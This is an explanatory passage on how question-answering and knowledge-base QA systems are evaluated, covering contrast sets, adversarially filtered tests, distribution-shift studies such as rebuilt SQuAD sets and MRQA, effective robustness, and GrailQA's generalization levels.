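The edits may simply have made the questions harder. To check, the researchers themselves answered at least 100 original questions and their edited versions for four of the ten datasets. Their scores fell by 6.8 points on the edited versions for Quoref and 3.0 for ROPES, while the systems' scores fell by about 15 on each. They report no human scores for DROP, although some of its edits added reasoning steps that would make a question harder for people too.

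A breakdown of 100 DROP edits suggests that difficulty explains only part of the system's errors. In small samples, its F1 was 67.5% on the 38 edits where experts had added reasoning steps and 47.3% on the 25 where they had reordered events. DROP's questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the passage, so the system may have relied on that cue.

Low consistency can look worse than it is. If a system gets 80% of originals and 54% of edited versions right, and its errors are unrelated, it will get both right only 43% of the time. High consistency doesn't prove understanding. Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can show that a system is wrong near a particular example, but can't confirm that it is right everywhere nearby.

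Researchers now edit tasks for AI agents too. MaxxBench, which Lo and Lo released in 2026, changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a repeat of the test in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper gives no human scores, so some of the drop could come from the edited tasks being harder.

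They also found more direct signs that Kimi had been exposed to test material. When they prompted it to list the instructions for a music exercise from another benchmark, it gave the four vocal ranges that a hidden test checks, though the instructions mention none of them.

### Questions chosen against one model

Some tests contain only questions that a particular model got wrong. Bowman points out that this model will score zero on them however capable it is, as long as it makes some mistakes. Similar models will also do badly. People often disagree about the right answer for legitimate reasons, so the same procedure could produce a test on which a careful person scores zero.

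In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured some of these effects using a filter that discards test questions if simple classifiers can answer them from the internal representations of a chosen "adversary" model. They tried 18 adversaries on four datasets, two of them for multiple-choice question answering.

Filtering with stronger adversaries left harder questions. On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. But the ranking of the models changed with the choice of adversary, and models built on the same pretrained model as the adversary did especially badly. The filter also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators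 disagreed.

This criticism applies to AddSent, which chooses the worst sentence for each system, so its 36.4% is partly a worst-case figure. It doesn't apply in the same way to AddOneSent or contrast sets, because neither selects edits by checking which ones a system fails, though both can still contain ambiguous questions. Jia and Liang checked 100 of one system's failures by hand and found one added sentence that could count as an answer.

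### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) used close variants to test current models on easy questions. They selected the questions in four steps.

1. They wrote 321 "seed" questions that were easy to explain, needed no expertise and would make a model look absurd if it failed. At least one of five models also had to get each question wrong at least once in four tries.
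2. They wrote four variants of each seed by changing names, the order of clauses or visual details. The answer could change, but the skill and the difficulty were meant to stay the same. Each variant had to make at least one of seven models fail. This left 315 families of five questions.
3. Four people tried each seed without a calculator or other tools. The researchers kept the 251 families in which at least three people had answered the seed correctly.
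4. They checked the remaining questions and removed 115 families, because of ambiguity, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that had changed the task. They then dropped one variant from each family, leaving 136 families of four, or 544 questions.

Almost half of the families that passed the human test failed the check in step 4. Editing even a simple seed question evidently introduces errors easily.

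Each model tried every question six times. The strict score estimates the chance that a model would be right on all of 16 tries, four on each of the four questions in a family. Suppose a model gets three of the questions right every time and the fourth right on five of six tries. Its single-try accuracy is 23/24, or 96%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six tries on the fourth question, and only five leave out the wrong answer, so the model's strict score for that family is 5/15, or 33%.

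The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the strict score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 98% on a single try and 92% on the strict score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came twelfth, with 91% and 63%.

This gap comes from requiring 16 correct answers in a row. The top 12 models did about equally well on seeds and variants, so the gap, unlike the drops on contrast sets, isn't evidence that the variants were harder. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and the rest came from questions that it failed only sometimes.

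When one of the top 12 models failed any question in a family, it usually failed only one of the four, so it probably didn't lack the skill altogether. Different models often failed the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Some detail of that variant may be unusually hard for models, or it may have a fault that the checks missed.

Results on text-only questions are better than the overall averages. More than half of the questions include an image, and mistakes in reading images account for 73% of the wrong answers. On text-only families, the top nine models had strict scores of 83% to 97%. In 8% of wrong answers, the model seemed to take a shortcut, either answering the familiar version of a question and missing the changed detail or accepting a false premise.

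Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had failed, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions. The objection about targeting particular models is weaker here than usual, because 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions were written, though many are successors of the models used to select them. People answered 91% of the final seeds correctly on a single try, but nobody tested them on the variants or on repeated tries, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. To keep the test out of future training data, the researchers published only 112 of the questions and kept the other 432 private.

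## Tests on questions from other sources

Users are more likely to apply a system trained on Wikipedia to news or product reviews than to add misleading sentences to a passage or reverse the order of its events. Researchers can imitate this change of source by testing a trained system, unchanged, on questions that people wrote about another kind of text.

### SQuAD rebuilt from four sources

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, built four new test sets for SQuAD from Wikipedia articles that SQuAD had not used, New York Times articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Crowdworkers wrote the questions with SQuAD's original interface, instructions and time limits, and for the same pay, adjusted for inflation. Each test set had about 8,000 to 10,000 questions.

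The researchers then ran more than 100 systems from SQuAD's public leaderboard on the new questions, using the exact versions that developers had submitted. For a human comparison, members of the research team answered about 1,000 questions from each set, after practising on 500 training questions. These are the F1 points that systems and people lost relative to the original SQuAD:

| | New Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon |
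|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems (average) | 1.5 | 3.8 | 14.0 | 17.4 |
| People | 2.7 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The small drop on new Wikipedia articles makes the other figures easier to interpret. Miller and colleagues split the difference between a system's old and new scores into three parts:

old score − new score = overfitting to the test set + effect of the shift + sampling noise

Years of reuse lead to overfitting to the test set, which is the amount by which a system's score on the old test set exceeds its true score on the old source. The effect of the shift is the difference between its true scores on the old and new sources. Sampling noise was only about 0.6 points either way on the new Wikipedia set.

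New Wikipedia articles come from the same source as SQuAD, so the shift should have almost no effect on scores there, and a large drop would point to overfitting. The drop was small. Across systems, each extra point on SQuAD came with about 0.92 points on the new Wikipedia set, whereas overfitting should have made the new scores level off as SQuAD scores kept rising. There may still have been a little overfitting, since the top system, XLNet, lost 2.7 points and an older one, BiDAF, lost 0.7. But people lost 2.7 points too, so the new questions may just be slightly harder. Either way, overfitting can't explain much of a 17-point drop on Amazon reviews.

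XLNet and the human team both scored 95.1 on the original SQuAD and were within 0.1 points of each other on the new Wikipedia set. On Amazon reviews, people scored 92.1 and XLNet scored 81.7, a ten-point difference that could not be predicted from the Wikipedia scores.

One possible cause of the drops is label shift, since Amazon questions might more often have the types of answer that systems always found difficult. Miller and colleagues tested this by calculating what each system would score if it kept its SQuAD accuracy on each type of answer and only the mix of types changed. The change in mix accounted for a small fraction of the drops. They repeated the calculation for the type of reasoning a question needs. About a fifth of the Reddit and Amazon questions they sampled required world knowledge to match the question's wording to the passage, compared with 8% in SQuAD, but this difference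 explained almost none of the drops. The systems must mostly have done worse on questions of the same types, and the researchers couldn't say why.

XLNet also lost nearly 10 points of F1 and 40 points of exact match on the New York Times questions, far more than other versions of XLNet lost. Exact match fell much further than F1, so the system was probably often finding the right words but starting or ending the answer in the wrong place.

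A shift can also occur within a single source. *Extending the Scope of Out-of-Domain* (Lyu, Foster and Graham, 2022) splits SQuAD and NewsQA, a dataset about CNN articles, by features of the questions and answers, then trains BERT on one part and tests it on the others. BERT learned to answer questions about numbers mainly from other questions about numbers. After training on questions with long answers, it gave answers more than twice as long as after training on questions with short ones, and it did badly on questions with short answers. The position of the answer in the passage also affected performance, but the length of the passage or the question made no clear difference. A random split hides these weaknesses because it puts every kind of question in both the training and test sets.

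### Six training datasets and twelve others

If a system fails on Reddit because it learned only from Wikipedia, training on several sources might help. Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019) ran a competition to test this, described in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*. They converted 18 datasets to a single format, in which the answer is always a run of words from the passage. Teams could train on six of them, including SQuAD, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The other 12 were for testing, and the organizers kept six of these secret until the end.

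The sources for the 12 test datasets included biomedical articles, film plots, school textbooks and English exams in China. The datasets also differed in who wrote the questions and whether the writers had seen the passage, so this test was much less controlled than rebuilding SQuAD.

Baidu's D-Net won, with an average F1 of 72.5 on the 12 test datasets. On new questions from the six training datasets, it scored 84.1. The organizers' system, a version of BERT-Large, scored 61.8 and 76.3, and the lowest-ranked entry scored 56.1 and 71.1. Systems that did better on the training datasets nearly always did better on the test datasets.

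These gaps of 12 to 15 points reflect both the change of source and the difficulty of the datasets, because some datasets are harder whatever a system has trained on. Miller and colleagues point out that human scores on SQuAD and NewsQA differ by 10 points. D-Net's scores ranged from 53.5 on the Chinese exams to 89.0 on questions that a program had generated from templates.

Fisch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Large on a few questions from each of six test datasets to see how much of the problem was unfamiliarity. Each dataset supplied between 674 and 2,948 questions. The system's average score rose by 4.6 points, but it had started 19 points below its score on the training datasets. The remaining gap could mean that these datasets are harder or that a system needs more than a few thousand questions to adapt.

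Training on more sources did not reliably make systems robust. Miller and colleagues built their own test sets and ran the MRQA systems on them. The best of these systems, Apple's Delphi, beat every SQuAD system on Reddit and Amazon. Many of the others did no better than expected from their SQuAD scores, and all the MRQA systems still scored well below people.

### The plot of i.i.d. score against OOD score

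Both studies found that models' scores on questions from the same distribution as their training data predict their scores on questions from other distributions. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) tested more than 350 models, with up to 175 billion parameters. It used SQuAD as the reference and compared each model's score there with its scores on 15 other datasets: the four rebuilt test sets and 11 from MRQA.

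They compared each model's F1 on SQuAD with its average F1 on the other datasets. Nearly all the models had a lower average on the other datasets, and the best models on SQuAD had some of the largest drops.

If the other datasets are harder on average, even a perfectly consistent reader would fall below the diagonal, so a point there doesn't prove that a model relies on shortcuts. When Awadalla and colleagues plotted only the new Wikipedia set, the models lay close to the diagonal.

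Models of the same kind fell along a line, so it is more informative to compare models with equal SQuAD scores. Awadalla and colleagues fitted a trend to the fully fine-tuned models and called any height above it "effective robustness":

effective robustness = OOD score − OOD score that the trend predicts from the SQuAD score

Suppose the trend predicts an OOD score of 50 for a model that scores 80 on SQuAD, and 62 for a model that scores 90. A prompted model that scores 80 on SQuAD and 58 OOD has an effective robustness of 8. A fine-tuned model that scores 90 on SQuAD and 62 OOD has an effective robustness of zero, but it is the better choice for the other datasets. In the actual results, the best fine-tuned model and the best model using in-context learning had similar OOD scores, although the fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD.

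The trend is straight only after each score p, as a fraction, is converted to ln(p / (1 − p)). This stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so a rise from 50% to 60% is a step of 0.41, but a rise from 90% to 95% is a step of 0.75. The larger step makes sense because the second rise halves the errors.

The way a model adapted to the task affected its position on the plot more than its size or design did:

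- **Full fine-tuning.** The standard method adds a component that picks where the answer starts and ends, then trains all the weights. These models set the trend. Fine-tuning in this way on only a few SQuAD examples left models near the same line.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning.** This trains only a small share of the weights, or a small set of added ones. It might be expected to preserve more of what the model learned in pretraining, but it made no noticeable difference to robustness. Neither did two training methods designed to improve it.
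- **Prompting.** Models that had no SQuAD examples, or saw one or four in the prompt, were well above the trend.
- **Few-shot fine-tuning with a prompt.** Here the model learns to write out the answer instead of marking its position. These models were also above the trend. For GPT models, effective robustness fell as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024.

The last result suggests that fine-tuning gradually makes a model rely on patterns specific to one dataset. The OOD scores need not have fallen with more examples, because effective robustness also drops when OOD scores rise by less than the trend predicts for the gain on SQuAD. The advantage of prompting is also hard to interpret, because SQuAD isn't really an i.i.d. test for a model that has never trained on it. Such a model has no SQuAD-specific skill to lose on other datasets.

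A developer choosing between two fully fine-tuned models can therefore usually pick the one with the better i.i.d. score. That score can't be used to predict how large the drop will be on a new source, and it can mislead when the two models were adapted in different ways. The relationship varied by dataset. On SearchQA, a set of quiz-show questions with search-engine snippets, models with better SQuAD scores did only slightly better, and prompting had no advantage except for the largest models. On DROP, fine-tuned models' scores rose quickly once their SQuAD scores passed 70.

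These regular lines are probably compatible with the earlier BERT experiment, in which models that differed only in their random seeds varied widely on one kind of sentence pair. Awadalla and colleagues retrained one model six times and found almost no difference in its average robustness. The BERT sentence pairs targeted a single shortcut, while an average over 15 datasets can hide large differences in any one weakness.

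Systems that answer questions about images show the same kind of drop. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned two pretrained models on each of four datasets and tested them on all four. On every dataset, models fine-tuned on a different dataset were less accurate than models fine-tuned on that one. The smallest drop was 5.3 points, and the largest drops were on VizWiz, which contains questions that visually impaired people asked about their own photographs. Some of the loss came from the scoring, which marks "on table" as wrong if the reference answer is "table". When human raters judged the answers instead, accuracy rose by as much as 33.5 points, and usually by more on datasets the model had not been fine-tuned on, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

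### Whether OOD tests find shortcuts

Researchers often treat a good OOD score as evidence that a system doesn't rely on shortcuts. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* They collected models trained only on SQuAD, including five of the most downloaded on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and ranked them in two ways.

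The first ranking was based on exact match on five OOD datasets. The second was based on how much models relied on five shortcuts found in earlier studies, such as choosing text close to words from the question. For each shortcut, the researchers divided SQuAD's validation questions into those that the shortcut can solve and those that it can't, then measured the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. For example, a model with 90% accuracy on the first group and 72% on the second would have a relative drop of 20%.

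If OOD tests reveal shortcuts, the two rankings should agree. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Without ties, τ = 0.75 means the rankings put 87.5% of pairs of models in the same order. The table also shows how much a model trained on each dataset relied on the same shortcuts. The paper gives two slightly different values of τ for TriviaQA and AdversarialQA.

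| Dataset | Agreement with shortcut ranking (τ) | Average relative drop after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 or 0.87 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 or 0.78 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (i.i.d. test) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Natural Questions was almost useless for this purpose, and SearchQA wasn't much better. The ordinary SQuAD test beat both, though it may have had an unfair advantage because the shortcut ranking also came from SQuAD questions. Averaging all five OOD datasets gave 0.76, which did not beat TriviaQA alone. Agreement was also weaker at the top of the rankings, where it matters most to someone choosing a model. The model that did best on NewsQA or Natural Questions could depend on shortcuts 23% more than the least dependent one.

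An OOD test can miss a shortcut that also works on the new questions. In the earlier example, the date picker and the reader both scored 90% on matching questions. On a new source where 95% of passages have a single date, the date picker would score 97.5% and the reader would still score 90%. The date picker would look better on the OOD test, although it would fail when users brought passages with two dates.

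Štefánik and colleagues found that the datasets share shortcuts. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD. But shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA was also the best dataset for exposing them. The researchers suspect format matters. SearchQA passages contain markers between snippets, and Natural Questions passages contain references, so a score on either may mostly reflect how well a model handles unfamiliar formatting.

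The study covered only known shortcuts and a modest number of models, so small differences in τ mean little, but the difference between 0.09 and 0.75 is harder to dismiss.

Success on one out-of-distribution test may not carry over to another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models on up to 128 examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets. One version of OPT scored 86.0% on one of these datasets and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%.

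Boglioni and colleagues also tested each model repeatedly during fine-tuning. Each time, they calculated the difference between the actual OOD score and the one predicted from the i.i.d. score, then checked whether these differences rose and fell together on two OOD datasets. They found no consistent pattern, because for some pairs of datasets the differences moved together with one model but in opposite directions with another. This is compatible with the lines that Awadalla and colleagues found. Those lines describe the part of the OOD score that follows the i.i.d. score, which Boglioni and colleagues had removed.

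### General-purpose models and their users

Most of the systems above learned the task from one known dataset. A current general-purpose model has no single dataset to compare a test against, because its pretraining text may include Wikipedia, Reddit, product reviews and the test sets themselves. Agrawal and colleagues noted in 2022 that it is hard to define an out-of-distribution test for models pretrained on so much data.

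One solution is to use questions about events that happened after the model's training ended. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) tests models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It compares their accuracy and how often they refuse to answer on questions from 2023 and on questions from August to December 2025, which is later than any of their training data. Lower accuracy on the later questions would be unsurprising because the models can't have learned the facts, so it is more useful to check whether they refuse more often when they don't know.

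Reading comprehension tests differ because the passage supplies the facts. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested language models on passages that had changed naturally from the versions in pretraining data. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) reports that performance fell by up to 70%. That is a worst case, and the strongest models of late 2026 are much newer than those tested. In Humanity's First Exam, the top 12 models did about as well on variants of easy questions as on the originals, but those variants were much closer to the originals than a Reddit post is to a Wikipedia article.

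Seegmiller and Preum's own experiment, from April 2026, used requests from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. The researchers kept the opening prompt and reply from 479,000 English conversations and grouped the prompts by date, by type of user (how early people had started and how many prompts they sent a day) and by location, such as California or Tokyo.

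They then fine-tuned small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts and replies from one group and tested them on prompts from another. They compared each model with an "oracle", a copy of the same base model trained on prompts from the same group as the test. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which gave the better reply. The tests covered 192 pairings of training and test groups.

Unlike the earlier studies, this one also measured the size of the shift. Its most sensitive measure, MAUVE, converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, sorts the prompts into clusters, and compares how the two groups are spread across the clusters. Scores range from near 0, when the groups barely overlap, to near 1, when they are alike. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96.

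| Difference between training and test prompts | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Most of the remaining comparisons were ties. The paper's headline figure, an average loss of 73%, is the mean of the three loss rates. Each loss rate is the share of comparisons that the oracle won. The figure doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 73%, because a model could lose most comparisons while giving acceptable replies that were only slightly worse than the oracle's.

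The effect of time was modest. Losses and the measured shift both grew with the interval between training and test prompts. But the oracle's training data also included earlier months, so the two models had learned from similar prompts.

The effects for users and locations are much larger, and MAUVE doesn't explain them well. By that measure, prompts differed less between types of user than between dates, yet the loss rate was twice as high for types of user. One possible reason is that some heavy users repeatedly sent the same template with small changes. No test prompt was in the oracle's training data, but near-copies from the same person could have been. The oracle would then have had the same kind of advantage that Lewis and colleagues found when test questions paraphrased training questions.

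The prompts also included requests for stories, scripts and CVs, which have no definite answer. A judge's preference between two stories is a different measurement from F1 on SQuAD. The experiment is most relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its existing users' prompts and then opens it to new users. It didn't test the large general-purpose models that most people use.

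## Knowledge-base questions with unseen relations or combinations

Each knowledge-base question comes with a reference query that lists the schema items it needs, so a researcher can compare that list with the training queries and see exactly what is new. This is harder to determine when a reading-comprehension system fails on Reddit posts, because many parts of the task could be new to it.

### GrailQA's three levels

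Gu and colleagues designed GrailQA around this comparison. Each of its generated queries has up to four relations and at most one function, such as counting. Graduate students judged whether the queries were plausible and wrote a question for each one they approved. This produced 4,969 query templates, which fix the schema items but let the entities vary.

Crowdworkers then reworded each question until it had five acceptable paraphrases. Other workers judged the paraphrases and rejected 17.4% of them. Finally, a program combined paraphrases with different entities and swapped official names for ones that people use on the web, such as "FDA". This gave about 13 questions per template. In a sample of 100 templates, Gu and colleagues found an overall error rate of 5.6%.

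Let S_train be the set of schema items that appear in any training query, and S_q the set that question q needs. The three levels are:

| Level | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| i.i.d. | S_q ⊆ S_train, and q follows the training distribution | The theatre question from earlier, when training has the same question about another producer |
| Compositional | S_q ⊆ S_train, but no training question has q's template | The theatre question, when training has `producer`, `staged_here` and `capacity` only in other queries |
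| Zero-shot | At least one item in S_q is not in S_train | "What home games did the Oakland Raiders play?", when training has nothing on American football |

The validation set has 6,763 questions and the test set has 13,231. Both are 25% i.i.d., 25% compositional and 50% zero-shot. The zero-shot questions come from whole subject domains that Gu and colleagues kept out of training, five for validation and ten for testing.

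The i.i.d. level is quite easy because each template has about 13 questions, so the training set usually contains questions that differ from a test question only in wording or entities.

### BERT against fixed word vectors

Gu and colleagues used GrailQA to test a model they called TRANSDUCTION, which writes a query one token at a time. A token can be a schema item, an entity from the question, a function or a piece of syntax, and each has a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning). At each step, the model compares its internal state h with all of these vectors and converts the results into probabilities:

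p(next token) = softmax(Wh)

Each row of W is the vector for one token. The model computes a schema item's vector from the words in its name, so it can in principle choose a relation that did not appear in its training data.

The researchers compared two ways of computing these vectors. GloVe, an older method, gives each word a single fixed vector, and the model averages the vectors of the words in a name. BERT reads the question together with batches of schema names, so the vector for `capacity` can depend on what the question asks. These are the F1 scores on the test set:

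| Model | i.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRANSDUCTION with BERT | 53.9 | 36.0 | 29.3 |
| TRANSDUCTION with GloVe | 51.6 | 18.5 | 3.1 |
| BERT, no vocabulary pruning | 42.7 | 30.0 | 23.4 |
| GloVe, no vocabulary pruning | 49.1 | 15.3 | 1.3 |
| RANKING with BERT | 67.0 | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| RANKING with GloVe | 67.3 | 47.8 | 33.8 |

Replacing BERT with GloVe halved TRANSDUCTION's compositional score and cut its zero-shot score by nine-tenths. On i.i.d. questions, the difference was 2.3 points, about the margin of error for 3,300 questions, so the choice would have looked unimportant on those questions alone.

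This comparison can't separate the effects of three differences between BERT and GloVe. BERT has more extensive pretraining, reads the question and the schema names together, and was fine-tuned, while the GloVe vectors stayed fixed because adjusting them made the results slightly worse.

Gu and colleagues name two reasons why new schema items and combinations are difficult. One is the size of the search space. For i.i.d. questions, a model can ignore any schema item it didn't see in training, but for zero-shot questions it has to consider all 2,038 classes and 6,265 relations in the part of Freebase that GrailQA uses. Vocabulary pruning shortens this list by starting from the entities in the question, following their facts for up to two steps, and keeping only the schema items it reaches.

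With BERT, pruning added about six points at both the compositional and zero-shot levels, and 11 points at the i.i.d. level. With GloVe, it added only 1.8 points at the zero-shot level. Pruning shortens the list the model chooses from, which doesn't help much if the model can't identify the right item.

The other reason is that ordinary language is hard to match to the schema. For the Oakland Raiders question, the BERT version predicted the correct relation, `football_game.home_team`, while the GloVe version predicted `sports_team.arena_stadium`, which appeared in its training data. Gu and colleagues found that this kind of error was common with GloVe and much rarer with BERT.

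Their second model, RANKING, uses the same network to score complete queries instead of writing one. It lists every query within two steps of the question's entities, optionally adding a count, and picks the one with the highest score. This narrows the search much further, because every candidate matches facts in the knowledge base. In their survey, Gu and colleagues note that Freebase's schema allows more than 1,000 relations for a person, but the game designer David Sirlin has only four.

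Even with GloVe, RANKING scored 33.8 on zero-shot questions, so narrowing the search can partly make up for poor matching. But its candidates cover only about 80% of GrailQA's questions. They miss questions such as "which chemical element was first discovered?", which doesn't name an entity to start from.

### A test with half the relations unseen

Researchers had found a similar weakness two years earlier in SimpleQuestions, a simpler dataset in which each question needs only one fact. By 2019, systems could pick the right relation more than 90% of the time. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Representation Mapping for Relation Detection in Knowledge Base Question Answering*, noticed that only 161 of the dataset's 21,687 test questions used a relation that was missing from training. They divided the data again so that about half of the test questions used an unseen relation, and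 called the result SimpleQuestions-Balance.

HR-BiLSTM, a leading system at the time, chose the right relation for 93.5% of questions with seen relations and 33.0% of those with unseen ones. With the same accuracies, it would score 93.1% overall on the original test set, which would almost completely hide the weakness.

Part of the problem was that HR-BiLSTM starts with a pretrained vector for each relation, but training adjusts only the vectors for relations in the training questions. When Wu and colleagues kept all the pretrained vectors fixed, accuracy on unseen relations rose to 57.8%, while accuracy on seen relations hardly changed, at 93.4%. The size of this gain is uncertain because results on unseen relations varied widely across the ten ways they divided the data. Adding a component that learned to adapt the pretrained vectors to the task raised accuracy on unseen relations further,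 to 77.3%.

Shu and Yu (2023), in *Distribution Shifts Are Bottlenecks*, later ran BERT on the same dataset. BERT, which reads the name of each candidate relation alongside the question, scored 85.8% on seen relations and 81.5% on unseen ones. The gap shrank from about 60 points to about four, although BERT did worse than HR-BiLSTM on seen relations.

These figures cover only the choice of a relation, with the correct entity already given. A GrailQA system also has to find the entities and build the full query.

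### How later systems narrowed the gaps

F1 on GrailQA rose quickly after 2021. All the systems in this table used GrailQA's full training set:

| System | Overall | i.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RANKING with BERT | 58.0 | 67.0 | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| ReTraCk | 65.3 | 87.5 | 70.9 | 52.5 |
| RnG-KBQA | 74.4 | 89.0 | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| TIARA | 78.5 | 90.6 | 76.5 | 73.9 |
| Pangu | 81.7 | 88.8 | 81.5 | 78.5 |

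ReTraCk and RnG-KBQA scored within two points of each other on i.i.d. questions but almost 17 points apart on zero-shot ones. The gap between i.i.d. and zero-shot scores fell from 35 points for ReTraCk to ten for Pangu. The gap alone can mislead, though. RANKING's was only 11 points because its i.i.d. score was so low.

*RnG-KBQA* (Ye, Yavuz and colleagues, 2021) lists candidate queries near the question's entities, ranks them with BERT, and gives the top five to T5, a pretrained model that generates text, which writes the final query. For "what is the shortest recording by samuel ramey?", the top candidate returned all of Ramey's recordings, and T5 added the function that selects the shortest.

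Ye and colleagues tested how much T5 relied on the ranking by giving it randomly chosen candidates instead. F1 fell by 5.7 points on WebQSP, an i.i.d. test, and by 27.5 on GrailQA's validation set. T5's rewriting helped less at the zero-shot level than at the other two, because T5 had trouble writing the names of unseen relations.

Some of RnG-KBQA's progress had little to do with schema items and came from training a better entity linker, which looks at the relations attached to each possible entity. With GrailQA's original linker, RnG-KBQA's overall F1 was 67.4 instead of 74.4, still 9.4 points above RANKING, which used the same linker.

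Shu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *TIARA*, ran a more detailed version of this experiment. TIARA gives T5 the question, its entities, a few ranked example queries, and the ten classes and ten relations that best match the question. The researchers then retrained it with some of this material missing. These are F1 scores on the validation set, without TIARA's extra rule that blocks invalid names:

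| What T5 received with the question | i.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities only | 86.7 | 57.7 | 2.3 |
| Entities and schema items | 88.6 | 64.4 | 50.6 |
| Entities and example queries | 89.6 | 72.1 | 77.2 |
| All three | 91.2 | 74.6 | 80.2 |

Given only the entities, T5 did no better on zero-shot questions than TRANSDUCTION with GloVe vectors, despite having far more pretraining. Without the list of schema items, it had to produce a relation's exact Freebase name without seeing it. When the names were in its input, it could often pick the right one. Pretraining on text seems to help a system interpret the schema names in its input, but not to supply missing ones.

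The example queries helped more than the schema items because they also show which relations connect to the question's entities. In one case, TIARA without the example queries used a relation for units of substance when the question was about the decimetre, a unit of length. Blocking invalid names added 5.2 points to overall F1 when T5 had only the entities, but 0.4 points when it had all three kinds of material.

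Pangu (Gu, Deng and Su, 2022, *Don't Generate, Discriminate*) has the best overall score of these systems. It uses a language model only to score queries that a search program builds step by step. The version in the table uses a T5 model with 3 billion parameters, but a version with the small BERT-base model scored 76.1 on zero-shot questions, so most of Pangu's lead over RANKING did not come from model size. Pangu's i.i.d. score was slightly lower than TIARA's. Gu, Deng and Su attribute this to brief training, which gave Pangu less chance to overfit to familiar questions.

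Even the better systems did poorly on complex queries. On the validation set, TIARA's F1 was 85.6 for queries with one relation, 75.8 for two and 48.5 for three. This probably explains why some systems do worse on compositional questions, which usually combine several familiar items, than on zero-shot questions, which may need only one new relation.

Many of the remaining errors did not involve relations. Shu and colleagues examined 50 of TIARA's wrong queries and traced 46% of the errors to entity linking and 26% to the structure of the query. Only 12% came from TIARA choosing the wrong schema item when the right one was available, and most of those were at the zero-shot level.

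### How the headline score depends on the mix

An overall GrailQA score is an average in which half the weight goes to zero-shot questions. Gu and colleagues chose that share to test generalization, and nothing suggests that half of a real system's questions would involve unseen schema items. Suppose instead that 80% of users' questions were i.i.d., 10% compositional and 10% zero-shot:

TIARA: 0.8 × 90.6 + 0.1 × 76.5 + 0.1 × 73.9 = 87.5

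Pangu: 0.8 × 88.8 + 0.1 × 81.5 + 0.1 × 78.5 = 87.0

TIARA's overall score rises by nine points, although its answers haven't changed, and it moves half a point ahead of Pangu. That lead is too small to show that TIARA would be the better choice. But a developer who expects mostly familiar questions can't rely on GrailQA's overall scores to rank the systems.

The zero-shot score also depends on which domains the researchers left out of training. The full version of TIARA scored 80.7 on the five unseen domains in the validation set and 73.9 on the ten in the test set. RnG-KBQA's score fell from 74.7 to 69.2, and RANKING's from 59.2 to 55.7. The test domains were apparently harder for all three systems.

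GrailQA's large training set may also help. Shu and Yu report that 98% of the test questions in GraphQuestions contain a schema item missing from its training set, compared with 54% in GrailQA and 4% in WebQSP. The version of GraphQuestions they used has only about 2,400 training questions. TIARA's F1 on GraphQuestions was 41.2, and Pangu's was 62.2.

### Measuring how new a combination is

GrailQA counts a combination as new if its exact template is missing from training, so a test query could count as compositional even if it differed from a training query by a single function. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) developed a way to measure how new the combinations are and used it to build the Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ) dataset.

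The building blocks of questions are called atoms, and their combinations are called compounds. Suppose the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" A good test question would be "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", because its names, verbs and question pattern occur in training, but not in that combination.

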